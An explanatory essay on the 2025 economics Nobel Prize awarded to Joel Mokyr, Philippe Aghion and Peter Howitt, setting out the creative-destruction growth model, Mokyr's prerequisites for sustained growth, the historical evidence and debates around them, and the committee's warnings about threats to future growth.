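# Joel Mokyr's 2025 Nobel Prize and the Prerequisites for Sustained Growth

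## What was the 2025 economics prize given for, and how was it divided?

The 2025 Nobel prize in economics went to Joel Mokyr, Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt for their work on why modern economies keep growing. (Its full name is the Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences in Memory of Alfred Nobel.) On 13 October 2025 the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences announced the award in *They show how new technology can drive sustained growth* (2025), citing all three "for having explained innovation-driven economic growth". Mokyr received half of the prize "for having identified the prerequisites for sustained growth through technological progress". Aghion and Howitt shared the other half "for the theory of sustained growth through creative destruction".

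Mokyr's half of the 11 million Swedish kronor in prize money came to 5.5 million. The other half, if divided equally, gives Aghion and Howitt 2.75 million each. Photographs in Nobel Prize Outreach's *Joel Mokyr* (2025) show Mokyr receiving his prize from King Carl XVI Gustaf in Stockholm on 10 December.

In the citations, sustained growth means income per person that keeps rising for generations instead of levelling off after each burst of invention. Creative destruction is growth through new products and methods that make older ones, and the firms that sell them, obsolete.

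Mokyr is an economic historian at Northwestern University, with a second post at Tel Aviv University. According to Northwestern's *Joel Mokyr wins Nobel Prize in Economic Sciences* (2025), he specialises in Europe between 1750 and 1914 and studies mainly the economic and intellectual roots of technological progress. He developed his argument over several books, including *The Lever of Riches* (1990), *The Gifts of Athena* (2002) and *A Culture of Growth* (2016). Aghion, who works in Paris and London, and Howitt, of Brown University, won mainly for a single 1992 article, "A Model of Growth through Creative Destruction".

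### Four centuries of little growth, then two of steady growth

Both halves of the prize were awarded for work on the same puzzle about incomes. Economists usually measure growth with gross domestic product (GDP), the value of all the goods and services a country produces in a year. Dividing GDP by the population gives GDP per person, which is roughly average income, and correcting for inflation makes it possible to compare one century with another. The measure is crude because an average doesn't show who gets the income, and because historians have to estimate it from surviving records for the centuries before official statistics.

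The Academy's prize committee published two papers explaining the award. The plain-language one, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025), contains two charts of GDP per person in England (Britain from 1700) and Sweden. In the first, which covers 1300 to 1700, incomes rose and fell with almost no lasting gain, although those centuries had windmills, heavy ploughs and eventually the printing press, and Newton published his laws of motion near the end of them. The second covers the past 200 years, when growth averaged about 1.5 per cent a year in both countries despite the Great Depression and other crises. The committee also gives a figure of "almost two per cent" for many industrial countries.

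These rates look small, but growth compounds:

| Growth per year | Years for income to double | Income after 200 years, starting from 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07% | 990 | 115 |
| 0.20% | 347 | 149 |
| 1.5% | 47 | 1,960 |
| 2% | 35 | 5,250 |

The 0.07 per cent in the first row is only an illustration of near-stagnation. Nobody would notice growth at that rate, whereas at 1.5 or 2 per cent income doubles within about one working life.

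Historians disagree about how much the English economy grew before 1700. The committee's English figures come from work led by Stephen Broadberry. *English Economic Growth*, by Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues, puts growth at 0.20 per cent a year between 1270 and 1700, enough to more than double income over the period. Growth was fastest during the years of the Black Death in the 1300s and in the half-century after 1650. *Growth or stagnation?*, an article on English farming in *The Economic History Review*, tests the Broadberry figures against other evidence, such as whether the harvest of 1300 offered enough work for the whole labour force, and concludes that farm output must have grown far less. The dispute affects whether "stagnation" is the right word for England before 1700, but it matters much less to the puzzle of why growth later accelerated, since even the higher estimate is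 under a seventh of the modern rate.

Like England, Italy and Holland had periods of growth, Italy during the Renaissance and Holland during its Golden Age, but in both places the growth faded. The question is why growth became sustained from about 1800.

### How the Aghion–Howitt model works

Economists had partly explained growth before 1992. Robert Solow's work in the 1950s suggested that accumulating machines and skills could not account for most growth. That left technology as the main driver but did not explain where new technology came from. Paul Romer then modelled firms that invest in ideas for profit. In his model, each new product adds to the existing ones and nobody loses.

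Aghion and Howitt thought this missed an obvious feature of real economies, the constant turnover of firms. In a typical year more than a tenth of American firms open or close, according to the committee's technical paper, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Sustained economic growth through technological progress* (2025). Yet national income rises fairly smoothly. They wanted a model with both turnover and smooth growth. Joseph Schumpeter had described creative destruction in 1942, but he expected it to bring about the end of free-market economies, whereas in Aghion and Howitt's model it can continue indefinitely.

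In the model, each product sits on a rung of a quality ladder, and an innovation raises its quality by a fixed proportion, say 10 per cent. The innovator patents the new version and can charge more than it costs to make. This monopoly is temporary because the patent covers only that version. Anyone may invent the next one, and when somebody does, the old patent becomes worthless.

What is such a monopoly worth to the firm that wins it? In its simplest form the answer is:

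value of an innovation = yearly profit ÷ (interest rate + replacement rate)

The replacement rate is the chance that a better product arrives in a given year. It enters the formula in the same way as the interest rate, because both make future profits count for less today. Take a yearly profit of 10 and an interest rate of 5 per cent. If the replacement rate is also 5 per cent, the innovation is worth 10 ÷ 0.10 = 100. If the replacement rate is 15 per cent, it is worth 10 ÷ 0.20 = 50. (The committee's version counts the first year's profit at once, which raises both values by 5 per cent and changes nothing else.)

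In the model, the amount of research other firms do determines the replacement rate. Suppose a successful innovation costs 40 in research on average. At a replacement rate of 5 per cent, a success is worth 100, so outsiders gain by spending more on research. As they do, innovations come faster, each monopoly lasts a shorter time, and the value of a success falls. It reaches 40 when the replacement rate is 20 per cent (10 ÷ 0.25), and extra research is then no longer profitable.

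An annual replacement rate of 20 per cent means one innovation every five years on average. If each improves the product by 10 per cent, quality grows by about 1.9 per cent a year, which compounds to about 10 per cent over five years. Profit-seeking firms displacing one another are therefore enough to produce a growth rate close to the modern one.

With a single product, this growth would come in jumps, and Aghion and Howitt showed that such an economy can swing between fast and slow periods. The committee's version has a great many products. Each year a fifth of them improve by 10 per cent, so average quality across products rises by a steady 2.0 per cent, even though individual firms still come and go at random. The compound rate for a single product is slightly lower, at 1.9 per cent.

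The interest rate is also set within the model. Household savings fund research, and people who expect to be much richer later will save today only for a higher return. Faster growth therefore pushes interest rates up, which lowers the value of an innovation and restrains research. If the interest rate in the example went from 5 to 7 per cent, the replacement rate would settle at 18 per cent instead of 20. Economists call a model in which all these markets balance at once a general-equilibrium model. In its plain-language paper, the committee credits Aghion and Howitt with the first such model of creative destruction.

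Some of this fits the data well. The committee finds that across American industries, productivity tends to grow faster where more firms close and more jobs disappear, though this correlation could partly reflect some third factor. In the basic model, all innovations come from newcomers, which is clearly too simple. In studies the committee cites, the entry and exit of businesses accounts for only about a quarter of productivity growth, and the rest comes from plants that stay open. Later versions of the model let established firms improve their own products and move into their rivals' markets.

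### Why there can be too little research, or too much

Aghion and Howitt also asked whether a free market would produce the right amount of research. The answer depends on the relative size of opposing effects.

One effect leads firms to do too little research. When a firm improves a product by 10 per cent, the next inventor starts from the improved version and pays nothing for the head start. Society benefits from the improvement permanently, but the firm that made it earns a profit only until another firm displaces it, which in the example takes five years on average. Firms therefore undervalue their contributions. Monopoly pricing makes this worse because high prices lead people to use too little of each new product, which reduces the return on inventing it.

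Business stealing has the opposite effect. Suppose the leading firm earns 10 a year and a newcomer's better version would earn 11. The newcomer would gain all 11, although 10 of it is profit the leader used to earn. A small improvement can therefore attract a lot of research, and growth can in principle be faster than is good for people. The leader in the basic model leaves research to others because it would gain only the extra 1.

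The committee judges that the evidence for whole economies clearly points to too little growth, citing Charles Jones and John Williams among others. That seems reasonable, though nobody can observe the ideal growth rate directly, and any estimate depends on a model. The committee adds that particular firms or industries may still be spending too much on research, so a uniform research subsidy would be a poor remedy.

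The formula for the value of an innovation also implies that a firm can raise its value without inventing anything, by making it harder for competitors to enter, for instance by lobbying. A firm facing a replacement rate of 15 per cent is worth 50, and it would be worth 100 if it could get the rate down to 5 per cent. In his Nobel lecture, *The Economics of Creative Destruction*, Aghion (2025) described a contradiction central to the theory, which is that the hope of monopoly profits motivates innovators, who can then use those profits to block the next innovation. In his view, regulating a market economy is largely a matter of managing this contradiction.

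Aghion, Howitt and three co-authors also reported in 2005 that innovation first rises with competition and then falls. In their explanation, the effect of competition depends on how close the rivals are. Firms that are level with each other innovate more when competition is fierce, because pulling ahead is the only way to earn a decent profit. Fierce competition discourages a firm that is far behind, because catching up would bring it little profit. As competition increases, fewer markets have level rivals, and the discouraging effect eventually outweighs the incentive to pull ahead.

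### Starting growth and keeping it going

Growth is permanent in the model partly because of an assumption that the next 10 per cent improvement can always be found, at a cost that rises only in proportion to the quality already reached. Profits rise in the same proportion, so research stays worthwhile forever. This was a sensible starting point for an article about rich countries after the Second World War, whose growth had been remarkably stable. It would have been badly wrong for 1400, when people had windmills but no continuing series of improvements to them followed.

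Mokyr received half of the prize for explaining how that changed. He used historical sources to study why earlier bursts of invention had died out. He concluded that one improvement could reliably lead to another only once there was scientific understanding of why techniques worked, skilled craftsmen, and a society willing to accept change. Aghion and Howitt studied an economy where this already happens and worked out what determines the pace of improvement and who loses from it.

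## What are Mokyr's prerequisites for sustained growth, and does the history bear them out?

In *The Lever of Riches* (1990), Mokyr distinguished two kinds of invention to help explain why early inventions so rarely led to further ones. A macroinvention is a radically new idea with no clear precedent, such as the printing press. Microinventions are the small steps that improve an existing technique, make it cheaper or adapt it to new uses. *Innovation as economic history* (Nuvolari, 2026) explains that Mokyr treats macroinventions as largely a matter of luck, whereas microinventions respond to prices and markets and account for much of the steady rise in productivity. Mark Koyama points out in a profile of Mokyr for Econlib that the car needed rubber tyres and many other improvements before it could transform transport. When the improvements stop, a new technique raises output once and growth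 levels off again.

Mokyr's prerequisites are conditions under which the improvements continue. He set out the idea of useful knowledge in *The Gifts of Athena* (2002). Mechanical competence is central to *The Enlightened Economy* (2009), in which he asks why Britain industrialised first. He discussed society's resistance to new techniques in *The Lever of Riches*, and asked how Europe had become open to new ideas in *A Culture of Growth* (2016).

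### Useful knowledge

Mokyr uses "useful knowledge" to mean knowledge of nature that people could put to material use. It has two parts. Propositional knowledge is knowledge of natural regularities, and includes craft experience and folk knowledge as well as science. Prescriptive knowledge consists of instructions, designs or recipes for making something work. For example, the fact that citrus fruit prevents scurvy is propositional knowledge, and an order to give every sailor lemon juice is prescriptive.

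Every technique rests on some propositional knowledge, but sometimes on very little. James Lind, an eighteenth-century naval surgeon, recommended citrus fruit against scurvy without knowing that a lack of vitamin C causes the disease. Someone who knows only that lemons work must use trial and error to find out which other foods would work, or whether the juice stays effective after months at sea. Mokyr calls the knowledge behind a technique "tight" when it includes an accurate understanding of how the technique works. An inventor with tight knowledge can predict which changes are worth making.

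Explaining why a method works also helps persuade people to use it. In the nineteenth century the Hungarian physician Ignaz Semmelweis found that far fewer mothers died when hospital staff washed their hands, but he could not say why. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences suggests that his advice might have had an impact sooner if he could have proved that handwashing kills dangerous bacteria. It adds that a better understanding of nature would have saved inventors from hopeless projects such as perpetual motion machines.

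Each of the two kinds of knowledge can help the other grow, and this feedback loop is the core of Mokyr's argument. His main example in his Nobel lecture, *The Past and Future of Innovation* (Mokyr, 2025), is the steam engine. He starts with Evangelista Torricelli, who discovered in 1643 that the atmosphere exerts pressure. Otto von Guericke then invented the first vacuum pump, which let experimenters remove the air from a vessel and see what the pressure outside could do. Denis Papin used the same force in a model steam engine, which Mokyr dates to 1707. In an engine of this type, steam fills a cylinder beneath a piston. When the steam cools, it condenses and leaves a partial vacuum, and the air outside pushes the piston down. Air presses on every square centimetre with a force of about one kilogram, so with a perfect vacuum it would push a piston half a metre wide with a force of about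 two tonnes. The design makes little sense to anyone who doesn't know that air has pressure.

Technology later helped science in turn. Engineers argued over whether high-pressure or low-pressure engines performed better, and Sadi Carnot's work on the question in the 1820s laid the foundations of thermodynamics, the physics of heat and work. Better instruments also advanced medicine. In 1830 Joseph Jackson Lister made a microscope lens that corrected the blur and false colours of earlier ones. Researchers could then see bacteria clearly, which eventually led to the explanation that Semmelweis had lacked.

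Mokyr argues that the loop became strong only after the Scientific Revolution of the 1600s, when investigators began to insist on precise measurement and repeatable experiments. He uses the name Industrial Enlightenment for the part of the eighteenth-century Enlightenment that applied this kind of inquiry to production. Its supporters made knowledge easier to find, for example by compiling encyclopedias and founding libraries and learned societies.

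### Mechanical competence

A design is useless if nobody can build it. Leonardo da Vinci drew a helicopter, but no craftsman of his time could have built a working one. Jacques de Vaucanson invented a lathe with a slide rest in France around 1750, some forty years before Henry Maudslay did so in England. Nobody in France developed this vital machine tool further.

*The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution* (Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda, 2020) collects evidence of how much British industry depended on metalworkers. When James Watt was asked what most delayed the building of steam engines, he answered, "It is always smith-work." Arkwright's water frame, an early spinning machine, had rollers and gears that had to mesh precisely, and mill owners recruited watchmakers to make them. Insurers listed a mill's machinery as "clockmaker's work". In one cotton firm's 1799 policy, that machinery accounted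 for £950 of the £2,950 insured, compared with £350 for the power source.

Britain's schooling was unremarkable by European standards. Scandinavia had very high literacy by 1800 but played only a small part in early industrialisation. Mokyr concludes that industrialisation depended on the number of exceptionally skilled people, whom he calls upper-tail human capital, rather than on average education. They included natural philosophers, who extended propositional knowledge, and the engineers, instrument makers and millwrights who applied it. The two groups met in workshops, coffeehouses and learned societies more often in Britain than in many other countries.

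Artisans learned their skills through apprenticeship. In the Conversations with Tyler interview *Joel Mokyr on Clans, Corporations, and a Culture of Growth* (2026), Mokyr attributes Britain's advantage to competition among masters. Guilds controlled training on the continent, but a young man in England could look for the master who suited him best. Continental manufacturers came to rely on English engineers for sophisticated equipment, and Britain passed laws to stop artisans from emigrating but could not enforce them.

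### Openness to change

New techniques harm some people, who often have more at stake than those who benefit. A hand-spinner may lose a livelihood to a machine that saves each buyer of cloth a few pence. Guild masters and other established groups have the same reason to resist, and more power to do so. Growth through creative destruction therefore needs a political system in which these groups cannot forbid new techniques.

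In the committee's account, the British Parliament solved much of this problem through bargaining. Representatives of different interests could reach compromises there that left both sides better off, whereas earlier institutions had given the privileged more chances to block change. Mokyr's own work, however, also describes how the British government sided firmly with innovators and repressed the riots when workers broke machines. According to Nuvolari, Mokyr found this exceptional in Europe, where other governments were readier to accommodate rioters, and thought it might have helped to start and sustain the Industrial Revolution. Most of the machine-breakers had no vote and so no part in the bargaining. "Openness" is thus a fair description of Britain's political elite, but not of how the government treated these workers.

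In *A Culture of Growth*, Mokyr traces the tolerance of new ideas to Europe's political fragmentation. A thinker who upset one ruler could move to another's territory, and an idea that failed to catch on in one country could survive elsewhere. Scholars also wrote to one another across borders in a network known as the Republic of Letters. Together these conditions created what Mokyr calls a market for ideas, an open contest in which thinkers try to persuade others and are rewarded with reputation or income. He gives special weight to Isaac Newton and to Francis Bacon, who argued that people should gather knowledge systematically to improve material life.

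### How much did early industry owe to science?

For a long time most historians thought that science contributed very little to industry before about 1850. The historian Donald Cardwell wrote that the new textile machines contained nothing that "would have puzzled Archimedes". Koyama similarly argues that James Hargreaves developed the spinning jenny by tinkering, without relying on scientific principles.

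Mokyr accepts that few inventions came directly from scientific discoveries, but he replies that science was only one part of useful knowledge and that its methods spread further than its theories. Nuvolari notes that the model figure of Mokyr's Industrial Enlightenment is the engineer John Smeaton rather than Watt. To improve waterwheels, Smeaton built scale models, experimented with them systematically and calculated which designs performed best under given conditions, without needing to know why. In Mokyr's scheme, Smeaton's results still count as propositional knowledge because they record a regularity in nature.

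This is a reasonable reply, though it weakens the official version of the argument. Nobel Prize Outreach summarises Mokyr as having shown that self-generating innovation needs scientific explanations of why innovations work, but Smeaton made progress with measurements and no such explanation. Mokyr's claim is better read as being about how long progress can last. Tinkering and measurement could produce the machines of the 1770s, but without deeper understanding, Koyama writes, the Industrial Revolution would have been a "one-off burst in innovation".

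If craft experience and folk knowledge count as propositional knowledge, then every technique in history had some behind it, and the claim that growth required useful knowledge is trivially true. Economic historians have tested two more specific claims that could turn out to be false. One is that the two kinds of knowledge became more closely linked before and during industrialisation. The other is that places with better access to knowledge or more mechanical skill did better than others.

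### The statistical tests

*On the shoulders of science*, a doctoral thesis from the London School of Economics, tests the feedback loop most directly, using computer analysis of texts. It finds that signals of feedback between propositional and prescriptive knowledge grew steadily stronger through the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. Patents that resembled scientific writing were also more innovative. This resemblance does not prove that inventors used the science, but the timing is what Mokyr's theory predicts.

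Dowey (2017), in *Mind over matter*, mapped what he calls knowledge access institutions in Britain, including scientific societies, public libraries, masonic lodges and mechanics' institutes, and compared them with patents from 1700 to 1852 and exhibits at the Great Exhibition of 1851. Counties with more of these institutions produced more inventions. Galofré-Vilà (2023), in *The Diffusion of Knowledge during the British Industrial Revolution*, found a similar and substantial link using data on lodges, friendly societies, libraries and booksellers. Where these networks were one standard deviation denser (roughly the typical gap between a county and the average), patents or exhibits were higher by a third to a half of a standard deviation.

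One objection is that industry created the clubs and bookshops. Both researchers argue against this, and Dowey's reason is that the institutions grew out of the Scientific Revolution and the Enlightenment. The objection still has some force, partly because Galofré-Vilà's figures for booksellers come from 1851, when the Industrial Revolution was largely over. Patent data also leave out the many inventions that nobody patented, so both studies use the exhibition as a second measure.

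French data allow a test that measures knowledge before industrialisation took off. In *Human Capital and Industrialization*, Squicciarini and Voigtländer (2014) used a publisher's list of more than 8,000 subscriptions to the *Encyclopédie*, a French compendium of science and technology, to calculate subscriptions per head for almost 200 cities in the mid-1700s. Cities with more subscribers per head grew faster between 1750 and 1850, and the link was weaker before 1750. More literate cities were more developed at any given time, but literacy did not predict growth, which supports Mokyr's view that average education was the wrong measure.

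Subscribers were often rich, so their numbers might simply reflect local wealth. To check this, Squicciarini and Voigtländer looked at noble families, another sign of local wealth, and found that they were associated with growth only where there were also many subscribers. They also examined a survey of more than 14,000 firms from 1839 to 1847. Firms in innovative industries were much more productive in places with many subscribers, but firms in old-fashioned industries were not. This makes it harder to argue that the subscriber cities were just generally prosperous.

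Kelly and colleagues tested whether mechanical skill helped explain the share of men working in textiles in 1831 across the 41 counties of England. They measured earlier skill by counting the mechanics and toolmakers born in each county among men aged 60 or over in the 1851 census, most of whom would have trained in the late 1790s. Skill, wages in the 1760s and access to markets together explained 70 per cent of the variation in textile employment. Literacy, local banks and closeness to coal added little or nothing.

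The estimated effects are large. The elasticity for skill is 2, so a county with 10 per cent more skilled men would have had a textile share about 21 per cent higher, other things being equal. The elasticity for wages is −6, so 10 per cent higher wages went with a share about 44 per cent lower.

By the 1790s, however, cotton mills were already attracting mechanics, so the industry could have produced the skill. Kelly and colleagues therefore used the price of a watchmaking apprenticeship in the mid-1700s, assuming that training was cheaper where skilled metalworkers were already common. The estimates did not change when they used this price to predict skill. They also found that skill and wages explained little in trades with little new technology, such as shoemaking and food processing. The design is careful, but it covers only 41 counties, and neighbouring counties resemble one another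 in ways that no list of variables fully captures.

### Wages, coal and empire

The main rival explanation of Britain's lead comes from the economic historian Robert Allen. In his view Britain was no more inventive than its neighbours, but it had high wages and cheap energy, so machines that saved labour and burned coal paid there first. Suppose a machine costs £10 a year and saves 300 days of labour. At a wage of 12 old pence a day it saves £15 and is worth buying. At 6 pence it saves £7.50 and is not. (The figures are invented, but the mechanism is Allen's.)

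The county results count against this theory, because industry grew in the low-wage north while the high-wage south lost its manufacturing. Mokyr adds that British wages were high because British workers were more productive, so labour was cheaper relative to output than wages suggest. Kelly and colleagues report that, adjusted for productivity, unskilled labour was no cheaper in France than in England, and highly skilled labour cost considerably less in England. They also give coal a different role. Early textile machines used little steam power, but cheap coal had for centuries provided heat for metalworking, which trained the artisans.

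These are good replies, but the county evidence doesn't settle the matter. Allen compares Britain with other countries, and a wage in Lancashire could be low for England and still high for Europe. Mokyr also leaves room for Allen's explanation, since he holds that microinventions respond to prices. Nuvolari judges that the two explanations will probably turn out to be complementary, with Mokyr explaining why Britain could improve techniques and Allen explaining why it was profitable to adopt them. That seems right, at least until somebody measures both across countries. Rosenberger, Hanlon and Hallmann (2026), in *Innovation Networks in the Industrial Revolution*, have begun to do this for one part of the argument, using British and French patents to estimate how hard it was to obtain knowledge in each country.

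Allen traces Britain's high wages partly to its trade and naval power, but Mokyr has consistently denied that overseas demand did much to start the Industrial Revolution. He restated his case for British skill in *'The Holy Land of Industrialism'* (2021), and the *Journal of the British Academy* also published responses from Maxine Berg and Pat Hudson and from Nuala Zahedieh. All three link British skills to the Atlantic slave economy. If they are right, mechanical competence and empire are not really competing explanations, since some of the skill existed because of the trade. Mokyr, Kelly and Ó Gráda give this some support when they write that the navy bought anchors, cannon and navigational instruments, and that the colonies bought nails and other hardware and stimulated the copper industry. It is still unclear how much less skilled British metalworkers would have been without these customers.

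### Population and living standards

Galor (2026), in *Engines of Growth and Inequality in the Wealth of Nations*, raises a different objection, about the step from technology to income. Before industrialisation, he argues, better techniques led to larger populations rather than higher incomes. If output and population both rise by 20 per cent, income per person does not change. This is a rival explanation of the stagnation that Mokyr attributes to a shortage of follow-up inventions. In Galor's account, incomes could keep rising only after technology had advanced fast enough to make education valuable and parents had responded by having fewer children and schooling them for longer.

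Mokyr's own view of living standards gives this objection some support. He said in the February 2026 interview that living standards in Britain were probably not much better in 1840 than in 1760, and he blamed rapid population growth. Kelly and colleagues find big regional differences, with real wages rising sharply in the north and collapsing in the south. So for about eighty years, the country where Mokyr's conditions were strongest had rapid technological progress but little improvement in average living standards.

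Galor does not dispute Mokyr's explanation of how technology advanced in western Europe, and his own theory needs technology to speed up before birth rates fall. He objects that invention was the main problem only for the leading countries. Most others could adopt existing techniques, but limited education, high fertility and the difficulty of adapting held them back. On this reading, Mokyr identified prerequisites for sustained technological progress, but sustained growth in income per person also needed a fall in fertility.

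### Necessary conditions or contributing causes?

The statistical studies find that places with more knowledge or skill had more invention and industry. This shows that knowledge and skill contributed to growth, but not that growth required them. Squicciarini and Voigtländer say that the knowledge they measure may itself reflect deeper factors such as culture, institutions or geography. The conditions were also not sufficient to make a country industrialise early, since France and the Netherlands had their own Enlightenments but industrialised after Britain.

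Mokyr argues that his prerequisites are necessary by pointing to societies where growth did not take off. The Romans had glass and a literate upper class but never made spectacles, and he thinks this was because their scholars despised manual work and never talked to artisans. China built sophisticated clocks in the eleventh century and later lost the ability to make them. Both cases fit his theory, but they would fit several others equally well, because Rome and imperial China differed from eighteenth-century Britain in many ways.

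The case for necessity is strongest for propositional knowledge after about 1850. It is hard to see how tinkerers could have developed the electrical and chemical industries without the science behind them. This argument is persuasive, though it rests on how the technologies work rather than on a statistical test. Mechanical competence had to exist somewhere, but a country could import it, as France did when it hired English artisans. By 1900 Germany led the world in chemicals and electricity, while Britain, in Mokyr's account, was still relying on its skills. The evidence that openness was necessary is thinner, and much of it comes from the British government's response to a few decades of riots.

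On the day of the award, Conversable Economist's *A Nobel for the Economics of Technology* (2025) called the winners fully deserving but said the prize citation overstated their work, because nobody has yet fully explained innovation-driven growth. The economic historian Gregory Clark went further in 2012, criticising *The Enlightened Economy* as a return to a casual style of history that allowed for too many causes. Nuvolari answers that Mokyr's books supplied hypotheses precise enough for others to test, and the work on French subscribers and English libraries supports this.

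## Why did the committee warn that growth cannot be taken for granted?

If growth became sustained only once certain conditions were in place, it could stop again without them. John Hassler, who chairs the prize committee, drew this conclusion in the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' announcement of the prize. He said that "economic growth cannot be taken for granted" and that people must uphold the mechanisms behind creative destruction to avoid falling back into stagnation.

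Productivity growth in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, was fairly stable for most of the postwar period but has been much slower since the 2000s.

### The four threats

In its plain-language paper for the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, the committee names four threats to growth: dominance by a few firms, restrictions on academic freedom, knowledge that expands regionally instead of globally, and obstruction by groups that stand to lose.

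The concern about dominant firms comes from Aghion and Howitt's model, in which a leading firm gains by keeping newcomers out. An unchallenged monopolist also has little reason to improve its own product. The committee thinks this may help explain the slowdown. It notes in the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' technical paper that in many rich countries fewer firms now open and close each year, prices seem to have risen relative to costs, and workers receive a smaller share of income. Égert (2026), in *Spinning Jennies and Silicon*, also blames weaker creative destruction and adds that the best techniques now spread more slowly from leading firms to the rest.

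Firms can become dominant without abusing their power. *To Infinity and Beyond! Anthropocentric Stories of Innovation and Growth* (Naudé, 2026) describes an explanation by Aghion and co-authors in which digital technology lets the most efficient firms expand into many markets and replace weaker local ones. Once these firms are established everywhere, newcomers find it much harder to compete. This explanation fits the data, but so does the reverse, in which good new ideas become scarce, fewer people start firms, and the established ones dominate by default.

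Academic freedom matters because of what Mokyr calls the market for ideas. His main contrast is with China, which led Europe in technology until the fourteenth century. The Chinese court controlled much of the country's technological effort, so ocean exploration ended when the court halted it after 1430. In Europe, a scholar or explorer whose ruler refused could look for another.

The committee's plain-language paper does not explain the worry about regional knowledge, but Mokyr's history suggests a reason. An Italian, a German and a Frenchman did the work on air pressure that preceded the British steam engine. If each country had kept its findings to itself, British engineers would have had to repeat all of that work. Access to others' work also matters in Aghion and Howitt's model, because an inventor can only improve on a product that he or she can study.

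Mokyr's most colourful evidence of threats to growth concerns blocking. In 1397 Cologne forbade its tailors to use a machine for pressing pinheads, and in 1579 the city council of Danzig reportedly had the inventor of a ribbon loom secretly drowned. Mokyr uses such resistance to explain Cardwell's Law, the historian Donald Cardwell's observation that no nation stays technologically creative for long before another overtakes it. The committee's remedy is to protect workers rather than their jobs, with unemployment benefits and help in moving to new work. Some evidence for this comes from American cities, where Aghion and co-authors found that job losses harmed people's reported well-being less if unemployment benefits were generous.

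Cardwell's Law also suggests a milder reading of Hassler's warning. When Britain lost its lead, Germany and the United States took over, and growth continued. Growth would stop everywhere only if opponents of new technology succeeded in all the leading economies at about the same time, which is much less likely than a single country losing its lead. But a new leader needs access to what the old one knew, so the spread of knowledge across borders may be the most important of the four safeguards.

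### Does technology run into diminishing returns?

Mokyr gave his own answer in his Nobel lecture on 8 December 2025, and the *American Economic Review* published a text version in July 2026. In the extracts that Conversable Economist reproduces, he distinguishes four sources of growth: accumulating capital, trade and specialisation, better institutions, and new technology. The first three are subject to diminishing returns, which he calls the "curse of concavity".

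In a standard textbook formula for the effect of capital, output rises with the cube root of the number of machines. If a worker with one machine produces 100, a second machine adds 26, a third adds 18 and a fourth adds 15. Each machine also wears out and needs replacing, so at some point another one is not worth adding. Trade has a similar limit, because the gains from cheaper transport shrink as its cost approaches zero. A country that already has good institutions also gains less and less from improving them.

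Economists disagree about whether technology has such a limit. Robert Gordon, an economist at Mokyr's university, argues that inventors have already picked most of the "low-hanging fruit". In Mokyr's summary of this view, future inventions will change life less than past ones did and will cost more, while public debt and an ageing population slow growth further.

The best evidence for Gordon's view concerns research productivity, the growth that a given research effort produces. If a million researchers generate growth of 2 per cent a year and their productivity halves, the same growth will take two million. Nicholas Bloom and co-authors concluded in 2020 that ideas are getting harder to find. Naudé reports their estimate that the United States has to keep doubling its research effort to hold growth in income per person constant. This conflicts with the assumption in Aghion and Howitt's basic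 model that the cost of the next improvement rises only in proportion to the quality already reached.

Drug development is an extreme case. The cost of developing a new drug has doubled about every nine years since 1950, after inflation, according to CEIBS's *Will AI drive the next wave of innovation—or stall it?*, an account of a version of the lecture that Mokyr gave in Shanghai in March 2026. That is 8 per cent a year, or roughly a hundredfold over sixty years. The trend is known as Eroom's law, which is "Moore" spelled backwards, after the law describing the rapid improvement of computer chips.

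Mokyr replies that science builds taller ladders, which bring higher fruit within easy reach. The best fruit may be near the top, and the tree is still growing. One of his examples is X-ray crystallography, a way to work out the structure of molecules from how they scatter X-rays. It helped reveal the structure of DNA and has contributed to more than twenty Nobel prizes. Another is the laser, which physicists used to confirm the existence of gravitational waves in 2015 and which is also used to analyse rocks on Mars.

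These examples are good evidence that science keeps opening up new fields, but they don't show how much research effort each advance takes, which is what Bloom and co-authors measured. Eroom's law is a particular problem for Mokyr's argument. Biology made major advances after 1950, including the DNA discovery he cites, yet the cost of developing a new drug still rose. Part of the increase may come from stricter safety testing and the need to beat good existing drugs, so it probably overstates how much harder discovery has become. Even so, it is hard to read the increase as a sign that scientific advances make further discoveries easier.

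Mokyr accepts that individual researchers now find it harder to master their fields, and he attributes this to the growth of knowledge. He is surely right, but the extra years of training are still a burden. He also showed his audience research arguing that individual firms may run into diminishing returns, while young, "hungry" firms replace them and keep innovation going. This is a better reply, but it depends on newcomers being able to enter the market, which is what the committee worries about.

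Growth can continue despite falling research productivity if research effort rises enough to make up for it. But the supply of researchers depends on population. Charles Jones has estimated that if the world's population shrank by 1 per cent a year, growth in world GDP would fall to zero in between 85 and 250 years. AI could change this by doing some of the research, and Mokyr expects it to help a great deal.

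The decline in research productivity may also have causes other than nature. Klüppel and Knott, whose 2023 study Naudé also cites, confirm the decline but attribute it partly to firms managing their research and development worse than they used to, which firms could in principle correct. Gordon seems to be right that progress is taking more resources, and Mokyr seems to be right that this doesn't prove progress will stop. The evidence gives little support to the stronger hope that better scientific tools will reduce the resources needed.

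### Mokyr's conditions for innovation

Mokyr is much less confident about politics than about science. Hassler's warning is mainly about firms and interest groups that block their competitors, whereas Mokyr worries most about governments, voters and the market for ideas. These concerns call for different policies, since breaking up a monopoly would address Hassler's but would not help a scientist who cannot get a visa.

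In the lecture, Mokyr set out four conditions for generating new useful knowledge. Talented people need incentives to innovate and must be safe from punishment for eccentric or contrary views. The market for ideas must be open and competitive, with no single body holding too much power over it. Original thinkers must be free to move wherever they can be most productive. Finally, government should be neither too controlling nor too absent, a balance he calls "goldilocks".

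Mokyr considers the incentives for science and invention stronger than ever. Universities offer tenure, the media can make a scientist famous, and a few inventors become very rich. Such rewards were much smaller before 1900, and the first Nobel prizes were not awarded until 1901.

Mokyr's main worry about the other conditions is that institutions may not keep up with new technology. They have usually adapted in the past, but slowly, and technological change is now accelerating. He compares this to evolution, in which species can adapt to gradual change but a sudden shock can cause mass extinction. He offers no measure of how fast institutions adapt, so the claim is difficult to test. Social media is one plausible case, since he thinks it may be making politics more polarised and harder to reform.

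The other dangers on his list are more specific. Populists tend to dismiss scientists along with the rest of the elite, and autocrats dislike free research. Tariffs, sanctions and support for "strategic" industries are costly and may slow progress. Hostility to immigrants drives away people who contribute heavily to innovative firms. According to CEIBS, the example he gave in Shanghai was that the United States had become less open to skilled foreigners by changing its H-1B work visas. False information also spreads so easily online that good ideas may no longer drive out bad ones.

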